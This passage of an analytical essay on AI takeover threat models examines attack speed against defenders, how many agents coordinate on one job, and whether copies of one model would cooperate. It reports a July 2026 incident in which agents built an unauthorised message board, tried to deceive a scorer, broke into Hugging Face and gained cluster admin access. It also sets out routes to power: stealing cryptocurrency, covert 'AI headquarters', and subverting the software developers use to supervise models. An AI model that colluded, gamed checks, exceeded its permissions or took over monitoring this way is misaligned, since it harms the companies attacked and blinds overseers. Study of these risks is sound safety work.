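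Some critics think people and institutions will limit the pace of progress, however fast AI becomes. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds to Amodei's earlier essay on the benefits AI could bring. The post endorses much of the essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human imperfections, institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei thinks. *Superintelligence 6* reports a similar objection from Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

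Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* extends the objection to politics. People have proposed creative reforms of American health care and defence procurement for decades. The article argues that political will is missing, and that it isn't obvious more intelligence would supply it. Amodei accepts part of this. *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a footnote in which he expects factors other than intelligence to eventually limit the effect of ever smarter AI.

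These critics are mostly thinking of progress that needs other people's consent, such as new medicines and reforms. Someone attempting a takeover could ignore permits and safety rules, but would still have to wait for factories to build things and for allies to decide. Slow institutions would also delay the people who would have to stop the takeover.

Speed could matter most when an agent needs to act before others can respond. Sandberg notes that speed is often valuable because it lets someone do one thing before another happens, such as inventing a weapon before anyone has a defence against it. Suppose a company's security team takes eight hours to notice an intrusion, agree on a response and shut down the affected machines. In that time, an agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do 80 hours of thinking, or two working weeks, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast can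 do 20 working weeks. The number of moves it can make depends on how long each one takes. Logging in to another server takes seconds, so the agent could act hundreds of times before the team responds. But if every move needs an answer from an official who replies once a day, the agent may not complete any in those eight hours.

Defenders can narrow the gap by deciding in advance what to do. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments tend to be slower than the people in them. Yet a shop can react to a theft as quickly as any individual if it already has an employee there to respond. Machines can carry out such responses without waiting for anyone. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire the airbag, and Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. A company could likewise set its servers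 to cut off any account that shows unusual activity.

Prepared responses work only against attacks that someone has foreseen. To respond to unforeseen attacks at the same speed, defenders would need fast AI of their own and would have to let it act without asking them first. Gwern expects competition to push people toward this, because as the machines get faster, the human share of the work takes up nearly all the remaining time. Defenders who did so would depend on their agents to stay loyal during a conflict.

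Fast attackers are limited by how little new information they get between decisions. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may rest on very little data. An agent that makes ten moves before its opponent reacts must make them all without knowing what the reaction will be. If it is breaking into computers, it can at least check whether each move worked, but if it is seeking political support, it has to wait for people to respond to find out.

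## How many agents divide one job, and what coordination costs

Dividing one job among many agents means splitting it into parts, assigning them, passing results between agents, merging the finished work and checking it. Coordination costs are the time and effort agents spend on messages, waiting, duplicated work and fixing mistakes instead of on the task. If adding agents increases these costs more than it increases useful work, the larger team does worse than the smaller one.

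### Where shared work breaks down

A job is easy to split when it already consists of separate pieces. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. While many tests were failing for different reasons, each copy could pick a different one to fix. But when the copies tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, all of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They could divide this work only after Carlini found a way to split it. He had an established compiler handle most of the Linux files, picked at random, and left the rest to the new one, so that each copy could look for bugs in different files.

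Agents also have to avoid taking the same part of the job. In Carlini's project, a copy claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, and the version-control software made any other copy that tried to claim it choose another. Copies of one model need such a rule more than people do, because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

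Passing results is harder, because an agent has to condense what it has learned into a message and may leave out the part that matters. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running on its other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Human groups make the same mistake. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a different problem, in which several models withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves, although they had been told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of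 the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

Agents dividing one job may produce parts that work separately but don't fit together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a fantasy game. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared code fell steeply as the groups grew. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the newest model, was the only one whose agents merged most of their work while also sharing files. All the games were bad, even when most changes were merged. Still, the differences between models suggest that coordination may get easier as developers improve their models.

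The last step, checking, determines whether anyone can trust the result. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop this.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest documented case of agents dividing one problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. The question was whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can ever reach infinite speed. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show it can break down.

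On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set agents to work on every Millennium problem still open, and on some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message other agents in their own group. On the problem about fluid flow, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it breaks down, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance.

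One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, and proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force acting on it. After this success, the company decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so it moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result to build on.

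Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. The group that solved the problem, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received such prompts. It finished a proof that settled versions C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it.

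If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, the totals are:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

2,700,000 messages ÷ 10,000 agents = 270 messages per agent

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. On average, each agent sent a message about every 20 minutes and wrote roughly 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. Unless the messages were very long, most of that writing was work on the problem rather than conversation. These averages are rough, as is the estimate of the agents' writing speed.

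OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

People made the main strategic decisions. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, and decided when the groups should share their findings. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved flows. In their version, the outside force became too irregular for the prize problem, so it still had to be made smooth.

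It is disputed how much else the agents started with. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work the two had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

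The problem suited a large group because OpenAI needed only one correct proof and could discard everything else, so it didn't have to fit the groups' work together. A computer could check the proof, although people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one they had meant to prove. The run doesn't show that the job needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI reports no attempt on the same problem with the same model and a smaller group, and 100 agents had been enough for Euler.

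### Controlled tests with small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent given the same total token budget, a comparison that the OpenAI run lacks. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising agents. The six task sets covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs.

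Each team had one of four structures. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated each other. Centralised agents reported to an orchestrator, an agent that split the job and checked the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let workers exchange messages. The table compares each team with a single agent. "Extra turns" are the additional rounds of reasoning the team used, and the last two columns give the change in success.

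| Structure | Extra turns | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% | – | – |
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

The error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, based on their token records, of how much extra work arises as mistakes spread. It does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, from 53 per cent for a single agent to 63 per cent for independent agents, and barely changed for the other structures.

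The type of task mattered far more than team structure. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, and messages between the agents took up tokens that the team could have used for planning. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read the news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed operations. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

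Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a 2026 version of the study, describes this threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal principle. The threshold suggests that as models improve, they will need teammates for fewer of today's tasks. But any single agent would presumably nearly always fail at a takeover, so the threshold gives no reason to expect teams to be useless there.

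According to a formula fitted to these results, a team of eight agents needs about three times as many turns in total as a team of four. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the token budget left for reasoning. That budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per team, whereas OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million tokens each. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of at most nine agents, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier. Their results are good evidence that teams waste computing power, but weak evidence about what someone with plenty of it could achieve.

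In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the team from 1 to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks and let the budget grow. Total tokens rose with team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, as expected when more agents share the same job, and then rose. This does not make eight the best size, because total tokens were still rising and this part of the study did not measure speed or quality. After eight, each agent used more tokens even though it had a smaller share of the job. Coordination is the likely reason, though Wu and colleagues could not separate it from other work.

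Their title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book by Frederick Brooks about why adding people to a software project can slow it down. Part of the explanation is the number of possible links between team members. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, a team of n has this many pairs:

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If all of them communicate only with one coordinator, 10,000 agents need 9,999 links. OpenAI's agents must have been closer to the sparse arrangement, because at most 6 per cent of the pairs could have exchanged any of the 2.7 million messages. Sparse links don't guarantee a better team. When Wu and colleagues organised agents around a coordinator, the team completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 per cent for the coding agent Claude Code, but took about a third longer.

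### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, arrived at a hierarchy by trial and error. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and unlocked the file. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the locks reduced the waiting, but with no agent in charge of the whole project, the agents still made small, safe changes and left the hard problems unsolved.

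Cursor then separated planning from execution. Lin describes the final design in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't talk to one another and know nothing of the larger plan. Using this system, hundreds of agents spent about a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code.

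The browser was a limited success. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that it "kind of works", and a Cursor engineer admitted that it was no replacement for Chrome. The project does show that agents can keep a large job moving without constant human help. Lin also reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, though more tokens don't necessarily mean a better browser.

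Two of Cursor's attempts at quality control slowed the work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for an "integrator" agent, which reviewed all changes before they entered the common code. Cursor also required every change to be free of errors, so a single small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor removed the integrator and accepted a small, steady rate of errors for later agents to repair. The system peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour.

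The structure of the code also limited the team. Hundreds of agents compiling one large program at once overloaded the machine's disk. After the code was reorganised into many self-contained parts, a later run worked several times faster. Like Carlini's use of the second compiler, this suggests that how far a job can be divided depends partly on the effort put into preparing it.

### Who would manage hundreds of millions of workers?

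One objection to Karnofsky's population of 300 million is that even a few hundred agents are difficult to run. A company that suddenly received a million new employees would not know what to do with them. It would have to write job descriptions, decide who reports to whom and stop people from duplicating or undoing one another's work. No human organisation has absorbed a million skilled workers within a year, let alone hundreds of millions.

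One reply is that copies can also manage other copies. Scientific American describes how one copy of Claude, working on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies vet its approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it. If every manager supervised 60 agents, five levels of managers could direct up to 60⁵, or about 778 million, workers. Directing 300 million workers would take about 5.1 million managers, less than 2 per cent of the total.

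So the quality of the managers' reports and instructions might be an obstacle, though the number of managers is not. News from a worker would go through five reports before it reached the top. If each report preserved 90 per cent of what mattered, only 59 per cent would arrive. Instructions can go wrong on the way down too. When Cursor's agents got a vague request to implement web standards, they worked on features that hardly anyone uses, and Lin observes that a large system amplifies unclear instructions. Appointing a boss doesn't solve this by itself. In Anthropic's game experiment, telling the agents to take assignments from a "CEO" agent made little difference.

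The objection also depends on the agents arriving all at once. Companies are already learning to organise thousands of agents, and by the time they can run hundreds of millions, they may have had years of practice. They could also give most agents separate jobs that require little management, such as serving individual customers. The objection is therefore much weaker if the number of agents grows gradually or they do unrelated jobs than if they appear suddenly and have to cooperate on one complicated project.

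### Which parts of gaining power can be divided

Searching software for security weaknesses is probably the clearest case of work that many agents can share and that could help someone gain power. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for weaknesses in 15 open-source projects, and they found 266 using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a particular section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The separate agents searched only the main parts of the projects, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the main parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per weakness found. The group's advantage therefore came largely from choosing where to search, though its members also built their own tools and specialised. An attacker can test a weakness on a private copy of the software, so checking takes little effort and alerts nobody.

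Agents can similarly divide the work of earning money through many small online jobs, since each payment confirms that a job succeeded. They can also divide the work of writing to thousands of potential supporters, although a friendly reply is poor evidence of what someone will do in a crisis. Other parts of gaining power look more like the Minecraft task. In a negotiation with a general or a head of government, each offer depends on the last reply. Choosing when to act is a single decision, so agents can't divide it, and they can't test it in advance.

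Secrecy makes coordination harder still. Cursor could tolerate a steady rate of errors because later agents repaired them. In a covert attempt to seize power, one careless message might alert the people who could stop it. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a revealing mistake, the probability of at least one such mistake would be above 99.99 per cent. Correlated errors would lower that probability, but many agents might then make the same mistake at once.

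An operator could reduce this risk by telling most agents nothing about the plan, just as Cursor's workers know only their own tasks. A worker that made a mistake would then have little to reveal. But workers that don't know the purpose of their task can't notice when it no longer serves that purpose, so the few agents at the centre would have to catch every such case.

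## Whether copies of one AI would act together

The teams described so far worked together because people had given them that task. Copies that tried to seize power for themselves would have to help one another without being asked, even if this might set back their own work. Being able to coordinate would not make them willing to, since their goals could conflict.

### Shared aims and private aims

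Copies of one model have the same weights, but whether they have the same goal depends on what the goal refers to. If training produces a model that wants a certain bridge to exist, all its copies want the same bridge, and it makes no difference to them which copy builds it. If training instead produces a model that wants its own work to get a high score, each copy wants the high score for itself. If only one can have it, the copies are rivals, just as two people with exactly the same character could fight over the last place in a lifeboat.

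Training could plausibly give copies of a model either separate goals or a shared one. Developers often score each session separately, which might teach a model to care about the result of its own session. They also train models to follow certain principles whoever the user is, which could give all the copies a common aim.

Copies with a common aim can still disagree about how to achieve it, because each has read different things. They can also get in one another's way. But they have no reason to cheat one another for private gain, which the Spanish conquerors of Peru did once they had spoils to divide.

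### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Copies with private aims face a harder problem, which game theorists study with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two copies each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each wants as many points as possible for itself.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy cooperates** | 3 points each | Copy 0, twin 5 |
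| **Copy defects** | Copy 5, twin 0 | 1 point each |

Suppose two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The dilemma disappears if the copies care only about their combined points. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other copy does.

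Even copies with private aims might cooperate, because a copy's own choice is a clue to what its twin will choose. Let r be the probability that the twin makes the same choice. The copy can then expect these points:

Cooperate: 3r + 0(1 − r) = 3r

Defect: 1r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 3r is greater than 5 − 4r, which is when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If r is 90 per cent, cooperating brings 2.7 points on average and defecting 1.4. If r is 50 per cent, the copy's choice gives no information about the twin's, and defecting brings 3 points on average while cooperating brings 1.5.

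Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. A copy's cooperation is good evidence that its twin is cooperating too, so the copy should cooperate. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, and the copy's choice can't change its twin's. If the twin has some fixed probability q of cooperating, defecting always earns the copy 1 + q more points than cooperating, so it should defect.

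Evidential theorists can reply that twins who follow the causal advice get 1 point each, while twins who ignore it get 3. Some philosophers think the link between two copies is stronger than ordinary evidence, because both are running the same calculation and it can have only one result. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to give answers more favorable to the evidential view. If that trend continues, future copies may be more likely to cooperate with one another than present ones.

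But an agent will rarely meet an exact copy of itself. Kundu and colleagues point out that the two would need the same model at the same numerical precision, the same agent software and the same instructions. Copies also differ in their tasks and memories. One that has nearly finished its task has more to lose by taking a risk for others than one that is stuck, and one that has just read about a broken promise may expect others to break theirs. These differences lower r, but not necessarily by much. Only the decision about whether to keep their word matters here, and two copies could make the same decision even while writing entirely different programs.

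### What models do when told they face a copy

Kundu and colleagues tested how language models respond to such a partner. They told nine models to get as many points as they could in a single prisoner's dilemma, and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

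Among the other models, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, and its reasoning tended to follow the causal view that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of the time when the figure was 80 per cent, and it went back to defecting as the figure rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Where the models did cooperate, they seem to have done so out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they regularly considered how to get the most points for themselves and hardly ever mentioned the good of both players. Copies that reason like this would stop helping one another as soon as they expected to gain more by defecting. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers told them that the similarity figure came from comparing random coin tosses, so an outsider might be able to win their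 help just by claiming to resemble them.

In other experiments, researchers told models that they were playing against themselves, and this did not reliably make them more generous. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a 20-round game. In each round, a player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they give, so a selfish player keeps everything. If both give all 10 points, each gets 16.

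In the first version of the experiment, Long and Teplica falsely told the models that their opponent was a copy, which changed contributions by up to 4 points per round. Three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when instructed to serve the common good, and more when instructed to be selfish. Much of this pattern vanished when the researchers reworded the instructions. They then had groups of four real copies play together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to seek mutual benefit, gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing with copies. GPT-4o showed no clear change, and Llama 4 gave less when instructed to be selfish.

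Newer models can do much better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that every other player was running the same model, then had each make a single choice without exchanging messages. They scored the results on a scale from 0 for the Nash equilibrium to 1 for the best joint result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in three kinds, including the prisoner's dilemma.

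The smaller models did well mostly in games where both players gained by making the same choice. Where they had to choose differently, several came close to the worst possible result because both copies picked the same option. In games between teams with three options each, nearly all the models that took part did worse than the equilibrium, though the two strongest models did not play these games because of the cost. Sinishaw and colleagues did not have the models play against strangers, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from knowing that the partner was a copy.

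Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation fell when a game had more than two players. Their theory implies that cooperation in their three-player game is worthwhile whenever similarity exceeds 50 per cent, so lack of incentive is probably not the whole explanation. The models may be worse at reasoning about several partners at once.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

These games are short and have no real consequences. In July 2026, a large number of agents cooperated in a case that had real consequences. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, and reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,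 reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

From 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 of the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

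The board started when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Many other agents were stuck too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. The next morning, a newer agent with the same task as the first agent, but a much larger budget, took over the first agent's notes. It then directed hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

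The agents also invented rules for working together. They set up personal mailboxes, announced which jobs they had taken and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posed as another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. When the attack on Hugging Face began to succeed, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. They took control of servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

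Agents had already built such boards during training, from May onwards, and OpenAI had erased the messages in early July. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were new sessions, started after the erasure, and could not remember the earlier boards. Fortune (2026) describes the agents as persistent because they set up a new board after the erasure, but their tendency to seek one another out probably came from the model's weights.

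### Why the agents helped one another

For most agents, helping the group was also a way to help themselves. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent, but did not have time to check the results carefully. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. A trick that deceived the scorer would have worked for all the agents, and the finder would have lost almost nothing by sharing it. The agents therefore had much less reason to defect than players in a prisoner's dilemma.

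Besides sharing what they knew, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task in order to get information for the others. One promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent apparently went ahead. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by doing this, and coordinators deliberately recruited agents with little budget left. Still, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, although many had the opportunity.

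OpenAI attributes the incident to four tendencies in its models: cheating to get higher scores, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The company thinks the communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. If so, the agents had learned that other agents are useful and applied that lesson where OpenAI did not want them to.

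The incident is therefore poor evidence that the copies shared a wish for power. They were trying to pass a test, and the agent that had directed so many others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing there that was useful for the test. But they did seek power as a means to that end. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and by 19 July agents had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Whether attackers want control for its own sake or to get a better score makes little difference to the company under attack, but it matters for predicting what they will do next, since agents that want only a score may stop when they have it.

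In this case, the agents could have stopped much earlier, because most of them already had an answer that would have passed. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, but the agents had read a paper that described a stricter scorer and assumed that OpenAI was using it. Hundreds of them worked for days on a problem that did not exist, and correlated errors would look like this in a real operation.

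### Expendable copies and rival factions

People in a dangerous enterprise usually want to survive it, and their leader has to take their fear into account. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that this might not hold for copies, though he was writing about brain emulations rather than language models. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If a copy cares about what its group achieves, its own end matters little to it as long as others carry on the work.

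The agent that founded the message board behaved somewhat like this when it handed its notes to a newer agent with more budget. Other agents hesitated. The agent that had tried to postpone its experiment wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. This worry about unfinished work is not quite a fear of death, but it can make an agent just as reluctant.

Copies that were indifferent to their own survival would be more dangerous in some ways and less in others. A group could readily sacrifice copies in risky experiments, and threatening to switch a copy off would not deter it. But each copy would have one less reason to resist when its developer shut it down, though it would still have a reason if the shutdown threatened something it wanted to achieve.

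Copies could also split into factions. They might serve different owners, pick up different goals from what they read, or change when a developer trains some of them further. Wijk and colleagues describe no stable factions among the agents in the OpenAI incident, but the agents did quarrel. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking a shared queue. In other cases, agents overwrote one another's work or gave their peers less than a minute to object to a plan.

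Rivalry between AIs would not necessarily protect people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different goals but negotiate a treaty to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor that serves their aims rather than those of the governments. The scenario is fiction, but the OpenAI incident supports the idea that different AIs could cooperate, since agents running on two different models worked together on the same board. AI factions may form around shared interests, regardless of their members' weights.

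Developers would like to use some AIs to monitor others, which works only if the monitors do not side with the AIs they monitor. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

### A refusal that all copies share

Shared weights could also prevent a takeover. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, every copy receives the same training, whereas soldiers each decide whether to obey. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the helpers decide independently, about 100 will refuse, and any of them might raise the alarm. If they all decide alike, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone refuses and the plot collapses, and a 90 per cent chance that nobody refuses.

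In the OpenAI incident, very few agents refused to take part. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few did stop, and OpenAI reports that some even took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, but none of those agents did.

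A model can refuse far more often in a different setting, even with the same weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during these tests, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. A developer can therefore strengthen a refusal in every copy at once without retraining the model, though anyone who gains control of the instructions may be able to weaken it just as widely.

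Other copies can also change an agent's mind. One agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. A different agent had concluded that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran the code after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

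## How agents could gain resources and hold them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lost their access when the company shut them out. To gain power over a society, copies of an AI would need resources that nobody could easily take back. They would start with no resources of their own, running on other people's computers and able only to calculate and send messages. To turn these abilities into hard power, they would need money, human allies, computers that nobody can switch off and, eventually, a way to use or threaten force.

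Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman have both tried to work out how copies might gain and hold resources. In their scenarios, copies could either act early, while they are still weak, or behave well and wait while people build the data centres, robots and weapons that the copies will later run.

### Acting early from a weak position

An AI that acts early has plenty of thinking capacity but hardly any equipment, so Shulman, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects it to begin with steps that depend mostly on knowledge. His simplest example is stealing cryptocurrency, which North Korea's government already does to raise money. He says an AI could use tens of billions of stolen dollars to pay people to do physical work under false pretences, though that wouldn't be enough to buy a national army. Amodei likewise doubts that an AI needs a body to have effective control, since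 people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a cautious world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of its computers. A single AI might still break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people and help them earn money. Those people could rent more servers in their own names, and to an outsider they would look like a small firm trading on the financial markets. Karnofsky calls a protected base of this kind an "AI headquarters". The danger would remain despite the world's caution, because plenty of computers would be available to rent and few other AIs would be competing for them.

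The copies might seek a government's protection. Shulman suggests that they could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind in AI, in return for land, workers and server farms. Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman replies that each government would fear that another might accept, and that the copies could first hand over something whose value was easy to check. The ally wouldn't have to be strong. Shulman recalls that American forces in the Iraq wars destroyed about a hundred times as much as they lost, largely because their weapons hit their targets. Better targeting could give a small ally a similar advantage. He also thinks an AI able to threaten a pandemic could deter attacks on its servers, much as nuclear weapons deter attacks on a state.

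Copies on this path are most exposed at the start. The chips they need are mostly in large server farms that people can identify. They could easily hide the model weights, because disks are cheap, but running a very large model takes many chips. They could make smaller versions of themselves, though these would lack some of their skills. Any person they tried to recruit could report them, and so could any government that turned them down. For these reasons, Shulman expects an early attempt to begin in secret. An AI might take the risk anyway if it expected a newer model to replace it, or thought that people would discover its intentions if it waited.

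### Waiting while people build

Karnofsky thinks it more likely that AIs will get most of their resources from people who deploy them across the economy for profit. Copies that wanted power would mostly do their jobs well, because people would then trust them with more. They would have little need to steal money or recruit secret allies.

But the copies would need to escape supervision. Shulman points out that developers supervise an AI with software, including programs that adjust its weights, record its actions and might one day detect its lies. If copies secretly gained control of the computers running these programs, developers would keep getting good reports whatever the copies did. People would go on building automated factories and armed forces, and might discover the problem only when the machines ignored an order. In Shulman's account, people could therefore lose control long before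 any violence.

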